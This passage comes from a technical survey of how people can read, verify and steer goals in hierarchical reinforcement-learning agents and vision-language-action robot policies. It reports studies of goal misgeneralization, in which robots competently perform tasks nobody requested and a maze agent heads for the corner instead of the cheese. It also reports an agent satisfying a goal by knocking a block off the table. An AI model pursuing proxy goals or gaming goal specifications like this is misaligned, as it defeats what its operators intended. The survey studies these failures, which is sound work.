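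Decoded subgoals helped Mattes and colleagues explain both good and bad results. In Frostbite, the images showed the way to the next level, which the player reaches by building an igloo. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the subgoals seemed to show only a higher score. A person could read such a subgoal correctly and still not know what the agent would do next. The world model also failed to predict the ball's movement, which Mattes and colleagues attribute to how little the ball changes the image. A decoded Breakout image therefore doesn't reliably show where the ball should be. Mattes and colleagues leave a closer study of which subgoals Hieros sets, and how its lower levels achieve them, to future work.

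Embeddings from DISCERN or temporal-distance methods come without an image decoder. Researchers could train one afterwards, but it would have to fill in whatever the embedding leaves out. If a goal contained only the position of the movable ball, the decoder would still have to draw the drifting ball somewhere, or as a blur, and a person might take it for part of the goal. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* describes how observations themselves can be too concrete as goals, if the agent has to match every pixel, or too ambiguous, if different situations look the same. Its method learns which observations are special cases of others and uses this to order goals from concrete to abstract. A person would have less to guess if the goal were at the right level of abstraction.

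### Regions with explicit boundaries

An agent can also use a region of states as its goal. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) introduced GARA, an algorithm that learns such regions while the agent explores. Each region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. GARA starts with a single box that contains every state and divides it where the agent's behaviour differs.

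Let R(G, G′) be the set of states where the agent may end up if it starts anywhere in region G and heads for region G′ for k steps. GARA looks for regions such that

R(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or R(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅,

so the agent reaches G′ either from everywhere in G or from nowhere in it. Suppose a region has one neighbour at the upper right and another at the lower right. Heading right leads to the upper neighbour from the top half of the region and to the lower neighbour from the bottom half, so GARA splits the region in two.

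GARA cannot test every state in a region, so it trains a small network to predict where the agent will be after k steps. A verification tool then calculates a set containing every output the network could produce for a box of inputs. If that set lies partly inside the target and partly outside, GARA halves the starting box along one variable and repeats the check on each half. It waits to do this until the network's errors have stabilised, because a policy that is still changing would make the boundaries meaningless.

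A longer paper, *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, tested GARA in a U-shaped maze where the state is the agent's position and velocity in two dimensions. Over 20 runs, GARA came close to the success rate of an agent with hand-drawn regions, while agents that used individual states as goals did not learn the task in the same time. In the run shown in the paper, one of the regions GARA found can easily be described as "in the top left corner, moving right". From there the agent can get round the bend.

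Such a goal has an advantage over a decoded image because the limits of the box specify what the agent has to achieve, and a person can see that a variable without limits does not matter. However, the regions are not always the ones a person would expect. In a larger N-shaped maze, regions that GARA had learned elsewhere and then refined worked better than the hand-drawn ones, which were too coarse in the middle of the maze. Since GARA splits regions but does not merge them, a boundary may also reflect a difficulty the agent has since overcome rather than a feature of the maze.

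GARA's regions are readable mainly because the variables already had names. This is even clearer in STAR, the method in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024). The Commander picks a region, the Tutor picks a state on the way there as a subgoal, and the Controller chooses the actions. The Tutor's reward is the negative distance to the centre of the region. Someone who read only the Commander's goal would know that any point in the region counts as success, but might not expect the robot to head for the middle.

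Zadem and colleagues tested STAR on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 30 variables. STAR succeeded more often and learned from less data than four other methods, including GARA, which could not solve even the simplest maze. They also proved that a finite number of splits is enough to produce suitable regions, and that using these regions causes a bounded loss of reward, if actions have predictable results.

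But the researchers chose which of the 30 variables STAR would use. They selected the robot's x and y position for the maze, and added its height for a task with a chasm. For a task where the robot had to look at a camera to open a passage, they used its x and y position and three orientation angles. The robot can cross the chasm by pushing a block into it as a bridge, but the selected variables describe only the robot, so a reader could not tell from a region on the far side that the agent also had to move the block. One of the other methods learned its own goal space without this selection. It failed on the camera task, probably because it favours features that change slowly and the robot's orientation can change quickly.

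### Goals made of true-or-false statements

Goals need almost no translation if a person chooses the vocabulary that describes them. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm's goals with four predicates, or true-or-false statements: two blocks are close together, one block is above another, a block is in the bin, and the gripper is holding a block. With two blocks and no bin, each goal has five true-or-false entries, so there are at most 32 goals, some of them physically impossible.

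A conventional planner finds a sequence of such goals that leads to the desired arrangement, and a learned policy carries them out one by one. Computing the reward only requires checking whether the predicates match. People can read the whole plan before the robot moves and change it if necessary. The agent succeeded in 90% to 100% of its attempts on each of eight tasks. An agent with the same predicates but no planner succeeded in 80% of its attempts at moving two blocks apart and at most 30% on every other task.

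That 80% is an example of how a reader can misunderstand even a goal in plain words. The agent without a planner had learned to knock one of the blocks off the table. This fulfilled the goal because the blocks were no longer close together, but most people who read "move the blocks apart" would assume that both blocks stay on the table. The vocabulary had no predicate for whether a block was on the table. With a planner, the arm picked up one block and put it down further away.

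In this system, people supply the predicates and the list of training goals. An agent can also learn part of its vocabulary. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes an agent for discrete environments that learns probabilistic rules about what its actions do. The agent looks for descriptions of states that would make its main goal easier to achieve if it reached them first, and adds these descriptions to its rules as new predicates. A person can trace each new predicate back to the sensors, although the descriptions may become long.

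A readable vocabulary can also lose its meaning when two policies learn together, because they may start to use the same words differently. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) avoided this by training the lower-level policy on human instructions and then freezing it. The higher-level policy then had to use commands that the lower level had already learned to follow.

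### Tests with human readers

No published experiment appears to have tested how accurately people can read learned goal embeddings. The claims about Director, Hieros and GARA rest on the researchers' own interpretation of their pictures. Prakash and colleagues only planned a study with human subjects. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists interpretable subgoals as an opportunity for future research.

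The closest experiment used ordinary agents with fixed rewards. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. The researchers showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked them to pick its goal from these four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

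| What people saw | Correct answers | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts, 40.5% for dots |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expected | 34.9% | 50.5% for losing a life, near chance for the rest |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 46.5% for surviving, near chance for the rest |
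| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | the most common answer was wrong for every goal |

The chart of expected rewards helped mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the sign alone. The highlighted images misled people, who apparently assumed that the agent paid attention to the same things as a human player with the same goal would.

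People's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were often highly overconfident. When they saw a description of the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. This gives less reason to trust a researcher's impression that a decoded goal is meaningful.

Reading a learned goal is probably harder than this test. Towers and colleagues' participants chose from four clearly described goals, whereas someone looking at a decoded image has to come up with the description. The participants may also have been biased towards sensible goals. Given descriptions of the next action, they chose surviving 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was correct equally often. A goal space an agent has learned by itself may contain many goals that would not occur to a person.

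The test does have a useful design. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes asking people to name an agent's goal or current subgoal, but notes that researchers may have to pick suitable states by hand and label each with a reasonable subgoal. With learned goals, researchers could get the correct answer from the agent's own goal-achievement function. They could show people a decoded goal and two possible final states, and ask which state earns the higher reward. In the two-ball scene, only the movable ball might be in the right place in one final state, and only the drifting ball in the other. People could answer reliably only if the decoded goal made clear which ball counts toward the reward.

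## Whether the agent pursues the goal its representation states

Even a correctly decoded goal does not predict the agent's behavior if the policy does something else. Suppose a person correctly reads the embedding (0.5, −0.2) in the two-ball scene as a position for the movable ball, but the ball ends up somewhere else. The arm may have dropped it on the way, in which case the agent pursued the goal but failed to reach it. Or the arm may have carried it smoothly to the left edge because most training episodes had their target there. This second failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent acts competently in a situation that differs from training but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

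*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces goal misgeneralization to proxy goals that lead to similar behaviour during training but not afterwards. If the target is at the left edge in 99.9% of training episodes, a policy that always goes left loses only about 0.1% of the average reward. Its regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and its own, is large in the rare episodes where the target is elsewhere. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

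An agent that proposes its own targets can also go wrong by choosing a bad one. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues proposed a distinction between competence in reaching a target and the validity of the target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how this distinction applies to such agents. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the agent needs an estimate of its own abilities to judge whether it can reach a target.

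### Cheese in the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

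An observer can tell these goals apart only where the paths to them separate. Mini and colleagues call this junction the decision square, and they analysed about 5,000 mazes that had one. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was further away, so its choice of goal depended at least partly on the maze.

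The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the image. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. To test whether the rest of the network relied on these channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by representing where the cheese is.

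A broader check gave weaker evidence. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese in the other maze was at a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. With 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge they would have expected a clearer difference if these channels tracked only the cheese, although the average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

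The researchers could also partly redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each square. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour only 2.6% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

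Other edits had asymmetric effects. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

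### What a separate goal input changes

The maze network had no separate goal input. The cheese was part of the image, and the network had to compute both where the cheese was and whether to go there. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a separate input, so researchers can keep the state fixed, change only the goal and see whether the actions change, without first searching thousands of activations for the goal.

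A policy that receives the goal as a separate input may still ignore it. If every training scene with a kettle comes with the goal "kettle on the stove", a policy that ignores the goal and always puts kettles on stoves makes no mistakes in training. The risk depends on how the agent gets its goals. DISCERN draws them at random from a buffer, so the policy can't infer the goal from the starting state and would earn little reward if it ignored the goal. Training on a fixed dataset that pairs each scene with one task does much less to make the policy use the goal.

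### Decoding, using and editing a goal

When researchers say that a network represents a goal, they may mean that they can decode it from the activations, that the policy uses it, or that editing it changes behaviour as predicted. Decoding a goal does not show that the policy uses it. For instance, in Sakib and colleagues' large maze, corrupting the distances in the goal representation hardly affected success. Even if the policy uses a goal, a particular edit may not have the expected effect.

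Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, turn these distinctions into tests. Their example is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations w·z + b, that estimates the height of the object a robot has been told to pick up. If that object was always a red mug when the probe was trained, the probe may simply report the height of the red mug. A quantity is *weakly decodable* if the probe works on data like its training data, and *strongly decodable* if it still works after the instruction changes to, say, a blue bowl. To test an edit, the researchers replace the activations z with

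z + (h′ − h) w / ‖w‖²,

where h is the current height and h′ the desired one. This changes the probe's reading by exactly h′ − h. If the edit works, the robot acts as if the object were at the new height.

They applied these tests to π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). A VLA is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. The instruction serves as the goal input, although a person chooses it, not the agent. They decoded task progress, measured as the share of the task's duration that remained.

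One probe explained 95% of the variance in progress, but its readings hardly changed when the researchers replaced the fruit named in the instruction with another, so it was probably relying on the images alone. They trained a second probe on examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled as showing no progress. This probe responded to the instruction but explained only 33% of the variance. The researchers also tried adding the progress direction at the first layer, but this did not change the readings in later layers or the robot's actions as intended. They tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit, so a different edit might still work.

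When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction to another one on the table, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the target and another object, the robot grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes. The second probe could detect a changed instruction from the activations, so the information was in the network, but the robot's actions did not reflect it.

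In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a robot would succeed. Given two moments from the same task and time step, the probes ranked them correctly about 92% of the time. The researchers then kept the images and swapped the instruction. If the score measured success at the instructed task, the original instruction should usually score higher, at least for images from successful attempts. It scored higher in only 53.7% of pairs, and the average difference changed sign with another random seed or layer. The test measured only the probe's score, so it does not show whether the robot would have followed the new instruction.

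The score was still useful for choosing actions. π0.5 proposed 16 short movements at a time, a simulator tried them all, and a selection rule picked one using the probe, the simulator's reward, and a check of whether the movement completed the task. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, but choosing a proposal at random already achieved 33.7%. The probe therefore accounts for at most part of the gain, and even that part shows only that an outside program can use the information, since the policy itself may not use it.

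Edits can also work as predicted without changing the goal. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, which had to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. Probes could read the mugs' positions from the activations, but editing along the probes' directions often moved the robot or the mugs the wrong way. The researchers then trained probes to predict the effect of an action, and calculated how a change in the activations would alter the action. The resulting edits shifted the chosen quantity steadily in the right direction in 138 of 140 states.

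They then applied such edits repeatedly while the robot moved. Without edits, the gripper was 11.8 cm from the white mug after 2.4 seconds. Edits to bring it closer reduced this distance to 9 cm, and edits in the opposite direction increased it to 20 cm. Edits towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the gripper about 3 cm closer to that mug, but the robot still headed for the white one, so its goal had not changed.

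### Robots that infer the task from the scene

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a common set of simulated household tasks. They first removed the instructions, then asked for different tasks that were also possible in the familiar scenes.

| Policy | Success with the usual instruction | Success with no instruction | New task requested: completed it | New task requested: completed the old one |
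|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column shows goal misgeneralization in policies with an explicit goal input. The robots skilfully carried out a task nobody had requested. Some of the other failures may reflect a lack of ability, since the new tasks were missing or rare in the training data for these scenes. In one group of tasks, removing the object that the old task required raised average success from 20% to 40%, so that object had contributed to the failures.

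The policies did not ignore language altogether. In the part of LIBERO where all the tasks share one scene, success without an instruction was only 3% to 10%. Fang and colleagues also found that they could strengthen the effect of the instruction. They calculated the robot's action with and without it and exaggerated the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without), with ω above 1.

When a separately trained policy supplied the action without an instruction, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%. It still completed the old task 36.2% of the time.

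High test scores can hide this weakness. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same type of policy trained with them. The second policy may have followed its instructions, but a test on these tasks can hardly show whether it did.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, could decode the instruction from the activations of all five VLAs they studied, but four of the five gave it less weight than the images when the scene alone revealed the task. To find out what the activations represented, the researchers recorded them during one task and copied them into the policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 repeated the recorded movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. If the activations had represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot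 should have looked for the cup in the new scene. On a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, and in all 50 attempts the gripper closed at the old position, on the wrong block or on nothing.

The activations therefore seem to specify coordinates more than an object. But copying them had much less effect on two of the other policies, at 52.1% and 57.0%. The researchers copied activations from late layers, where the network may have almost finished computing the movement, so earlier layers could still represent the task in terms of objects.

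Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured the effect on the predicted movements. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". They reacted comparatively little to synonyms, as they should, but they also reacted comparatively little to the names of objects that were not in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi stress that these results show where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

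A robot can also respond too strongly to its instruction and reach for the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes instructions that affect a robot's movement directly, bypassing the part of the network that finds the named object in the image. Its remedy for π0.5 strengthens the link between the object's name and the image and weakens the direct effect of the words.

### Changing the goal halfway

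Once a robot is moving toward the oven, its position reveals its task, even if the scene allows many tasks. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested in *ReSteer* whether VLAs could still respond to a new instruction at that point. They interrupted each task at several moments and switched the instruction to each of the other tasks in the same scene. The three policies they tested succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks, but only 25% to 40% of the time after a switch.

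Chen and colleagues blame the training data. People usually record demonstrations of each task separately, so the instruction matters mainly at the start, and after that the policy can simply continue the movement. To find the states where this happens, they measure the mutual information between the instruction L and the action A in a given state s:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L).

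Suppose the instruction is equally likely to be "close the oven" or "put the bowl in the sink". If the robot moves towards the oven 90% of the time whatever the instruction, the mutual information between instruction and movement is zero. If it moves towards the oven 90% of the time with the first instruction and 70% with the second, the mutual information is 0.05 bits. If the 70% drops to 10%, the mutual information rises to 0.53 bits.

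The robot must act differently to carry out each of the two tasks, so a low value of the measure rules out steering by instruction. A high value does not guarantee it, since a robot that always did the opposite of what it was told would also score highly. In the experiments, the measure correlated with success after a switch at 0.74, and at more than 0.9 among versions of π0.5.

To improve the policies, Chen and colleagues generated short movements that lead from the middle of one task into another, so that the training data paired similar states with different instructions and actions. On a real robot, the success rate after a switch rose from 33% to 73%, with little loss on single tasks.

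RIG's relabelling already does something similar. It pairs stored steps with newly drawn goals, so the policy learns what to do in the same state for different goals. Offline methods that take substitute goals only from later in the same trajectory provide less of this contrast, unless different trajectories pass through similar states. An agent that practises its own goals may therefore be less likely to ignore them than a robot trained on demonstrations, but these VLA studies all used instructions written by people, so they did not test this for a learned goal space.

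### Are there goals inside the network to find?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. They say such a measurement shows only how well a model that assumes goals fits the system. One reason they give is *multiple realizability*: two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a single system may contain several mechanisms for it. They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it recognises only something yellow.

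Rajcic and Søgaard support the first argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tested whether another classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment is weak evidence against probes of activations. As with goal embeddings, an invertible matrix can transform the two layers of weights in a linear network, W₁ and W₂, without changing what the network computes. Reordering ten hidden units alone gives about 3.6 million equivalent versions. Networks trained separately will usually end up with different versions, which makes their raw weights hard to compare. The product W₂W₁ is the same for all these versions, and a classifier that received it might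 well have identified the task. A probe of activations avoids the problem because researchers normally train and use it on the same network, where the arrangement stays fixed. Mini and colleagues, for example, needed to find the cheese channels in only one network.

Multiple realizability still limits what such probes can establish. A probe, like a dictionary of goal embeddings, may not work on another agent. A failed edit also does not prove that the policy makes no use of a quantity, because the network may also represent that quantity elsewhere. The maze network, for example, had ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels.

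It is harder to tell from activations alone whether a channel represents cheese or anything yellow, because it would be active at the yellow cheese in either case. Researchers would have to put yellow objects and differently coloured cheese in the maze and see where the agent goes. Grant and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the object, and found that the robot arm returned to the old position.

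Part of this is easier with goal-conditioned agents, because researchers can compare the behaviour with the goal-achievement function. In the two-ball scene, they can calculate which final positions fulfil a goal embedding and check whether the arm produces them. But the comparison is informative only if different goals require different actions. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid without cheese, where nobody can tell a search for cheese from random wandering. Likewise, a robot that follows its instruction and one that ignores it look the same in a scene with only one familiar task. For a learned goal space, a useful test would start the agent in a state that training had nearly always paired with one goal, and give it an embedding that requires it to do something else.

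## How people can steer the goals an agent discovers

Even if an agent reliably pursues the goals in its goal space, people still need a say in which goals those are. An agent is *steerable* if a person can set, restrict or change its goals with the intended effect on its behaviour. Editing activations inside the network has had mixed results so far, but people can also:

- command a goal after training, for example with a goal image;
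- limit which goals or states the agent may use;
- change which differences between states count, either in judging success or in deciding what is new behaviour;
- reward preferred behaviour while the agent is still discovering what it can do.

Commanding a goal is the most convenient of these, because the person does not have to take part in training, but it gives the least control.

### A vase on the way to the door

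Suppose a household robot has learned its own goal space, and a person tells it to go to the door. A vase stands on the direct path. The person wants the robot to reach the door without breaking the vase.

The goal space may not contain the vase. An autoencoder can drop a small object, METRA with two latent variables mostly encodes the robot's location, and DISCERN can leave out features that are hard to control. Let s₁ be the state with the robot at the door and the vase intact, and s₂ the same state with the vase broken. If the encoder φ has dropped the vase, then φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), and for every goal embedding z

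−‖φ(s₁) − z‖ = −‖φ(s₂) − z‖.

A goal image with an intact vase gets the same embedding as one with shards on the floor, so both outcomes earn the same reward whatever the person commands. The vase may still appear in the policy's camera image, but the reward doesn't encourage the robot to go around it unless the vase slows the robot down.

Now suppose the goal space does contain the vase, and the person commands "at the door, with the vase intact". The robot cannot reach this goal after breaking the vase, so the command discourages the routes most likely to break it, but the robot may still take a risky one. For example, if the robot earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, with γ = 0.99, it may have a direct path that takes 20 steps and breaks the vase 10% of the time, and a detour that takes 60 steps and never breaks it. The expected discounted reward is 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.74 for the direct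 path and 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 for the detour, so the robot takes the direct path. It would accept a 10% chance of breaking the vase to save 11 steps. The command also does nothing to prevent harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as frightening the cat.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give a similar example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. One of their earlier methods used human preferences to select desirable goals. In a simulated room with hazardous areas, an agent trained with that method learned to reach some of these safe goals by unsafe routes.

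### Choosing which features have to match

A complete goal image has a different drawback, which is that it specifies too much. Besides the robot and the vase, it fixes the position of every chair and the angle of the robot's arm. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let the user mark the features that matter and leave the rest free. The user supplies a reference state g and a mask q, a list with a 1 for each number in the state that has to match and a 0 for each one that does not. The distance to the goal is

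d(s, g) = Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ qᵢ,

and the agent succeeds when this distance falls below a tolerance. The goal is then the set of all states that match on the marked features.

In the two-ball scene, suppose the reference state is (0.5, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1), where the last two numbers describe the drifting ball, and the agent ends in (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If all four numbers count, the distance is 0.8² / 4 = 0.16. With the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), the distance is zero because the movable ball's position matches the reference.

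The agent learns to use masks through an extension of hindsight relabelling. A trajectory that reaches a state has also reached every goal set containing that state, so for each stored step the algorithm picks a reference state and a random mask. The mask may mark the whole state, scattered numbers in it or a block of neighbouring ones. The policy receives the mask and the marked parts of the current and reference states. The rest of the learning algorithm is unchanged.

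Vélez García and colleagues tested this on OGBench with five offline learning algorithms. On tasks where a robot arm handles objects, average success rose from 24.5% with complete states as goals to 55.0% with masks. Agents that trained only on the variables used in the official test reached 60.6% but could not accept any other kind of goal. In mazes where the state is little more than a position, masks made no difference on average. For a four-legged robot in a medium maze, masks lowered success from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another.

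The researchers also gave a single trained agent several kinds of goals for the same cube, changing only the mask.

| What had to match | Agent trained on complete states | Agent trained with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube orientation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and orientation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position, orientation and opening | 59% | 85% |

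The user can therefore change what counts as success without retraining, but only for combinations of features that the agent has learned well. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that interference between the features or a lack of suitable data may explain the poor result for the cube's position and orientation together.

In all of these experiments, each number in the state had a known meaning. In a learned embedding, one entry may mix several features, so masking it would remove part of each. The researchers expect a version for camera images to need separate representations of objects, or other features that a user can refer to.

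Masks also make it easier to forget to protect the vase. A complete goal image gives the vase some protection because the vase is in the picture. If the user marks only the robot's position, the robot may change the vase, so the user has to remember to mark everything worth protecting. Even if the user marks the vase, the mask does not restrict the route the robot takes. In the test with the cube, an attempt counted as a success as soon as any state met the condition, whatever happened afterwards.

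### Is it enough to choose a safe goal later?

An agent rewarded for covering all states practises reaching harmful ones as well as good ones, even if nobody ever commands it to reach the harmful ones. Maximum-entropy goal setting would even give the agent extra practice at breaking a vase, because a broken vase is a rare outcome. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025), a simulated cheetah robot trained to discover diverse skills learned to roll in all directions, when people would prefer it to run.

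*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this practice takes place in forbidden areas. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot started at the centre of an open plane, and only the northern quarter counted as safe. METRA spread its skills in all directions, so only 20.4% of the cells it visited were safe. A physical robot practising this way could do damage long before a user chose the first goal.

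Practice in simulation harms nobody, so the argument depends on what the agent does afterwards. In Hussonnois and colleagues' experiments, which test this directly, safe destinations were not enough to keep an agent out of hazards. The agent discovered skills in a circular room with four hazardous areas, using LSD, a forerunner of METRA that rewards travelling far in ordinary distance. A controller then learned to combine these skills to reach random goals. All the starting points and goals lay outside the hazards, as a careful user would choose them, but the controller received no information about where the hazards were. It reached 99.5% of the goals with an average safety cost of 12.01. With skills that had also learned from preferences, it reached 98.5% with an average safety cost of 6.7.

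The user could penalize the controller for entering hazards, and the controller might then find safe routes with the original skills. But this would be a second intervention, and someone would have to know about the hazards and describe them.

### Ruling out states in advance

Safety-constrained skill discovery puts such a description into training. Kim and colleagues introduced a version in which a user defines safety constraints, and a *safety critic*, a value function for future violations, learns from them. Methods of this kind can use a Lagrangian objective, which in simplified form is

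expected reward − λ(expected violations − permitted violations).

The algorithm raises λ when the agent violates the constraints too often and lowers it when violations are below the allowed level. The constraints apply at every step, so they cover the agent's route as well as its destination. For example, a user could require the robot to stay at least 20 cm from the vase at all times.

Hussonnois and colleagues object that this approach is limited to what the user already knows, and so cannot adapt to dangers the agent meets unexpectedly. The user has to think of the vase before training and have some way of detecting it.

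People can also restrict which goals an agent may pursue. *SkillHarness* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. A model proposes goals for the agent to practise, taking into account the environment, a safety policy and the skills learned so far. Each skill has conditions for when the agent may use it. But if people restrict only the goals, the agent may still do something harmful while pursuing a permitted one.

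### Rewarding preferred behaviour

With preferences, people do not have to write down a rule in advance. They only have to judge behaviour when they see it. In Hussonnois and colleagues' method, HaSD, a person compares two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices. If it assigns total rewards R₁ and R₂ to the two pieces, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

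exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. The agent then maximises

α · r_pref + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

where r_pref is the learned reward, the second term is the usual reward for travelling far in direction z, and α sets the balance between them. A person who sees one robot brush past the vase and another go round it can prefer the second, even though both end at the door. The reward model receives the state and action directly, so it can learn this preference even if the goal embedding has dropped the vase.

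COLLIE uses labels instead of comparisons. A person marks short segments of behaviour as good, neutral or bad. For each state s, the algorithm finds the distance in METRA's latent space to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, turns the three distances into probabilities with a softmax, and computes a weight

w(s) = 0 · p(bad) + 1 · p(neutral) + 2 · p(good).

The agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is then

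w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

If a state coincides with a bad example and is 3 units from the nearest neutral example and 5 from the nearest good one, its weight is about 0.06, so movement there earns almost no reward. Luan and colleagues derive this reward by changing METRA's distance constraint so that a step in a bad region counts as a shorter distance. In this method, rewarding preferred behaviour is nearly the same as changing which differences between states count.

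COLLIE needs few labels because each one also affects nearby states in the latent space. This relies on successive states being about equally desirable, which is usually true when an agent walks into a forbidden area but not when it breaks a vase. The states before and after the break are one step apart, so METRA's constraint keeps their embeddings at most one unit apart. If a person labels the intact state good and the broken state bad, and all other examples are far away, the weights at that maximum distance are 1.46 and 0.54. The agent would still get 37% as much reward for moving with the vase broken as for moving with it intact. If the latent space doesn't represent the vase at all, the two weights are equal and the labels have no effect.

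### How much human input this takes

Most of the people in these studies were simulated. For HaSD, a program with access to the true reward judged 1,280 pairs in the circular room and 2,800 in each more complex environment, which included robots that had to avoid hazards or push a box. With only 40 judgements in the circular room, HaSD respected the hazards no better than LSD. In one test with real people, the researchers themselves compared 1,400 pairs in an hour, or about one every 2.6 seconds. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it in place of a person during training. The results were similar to those with the true reward.

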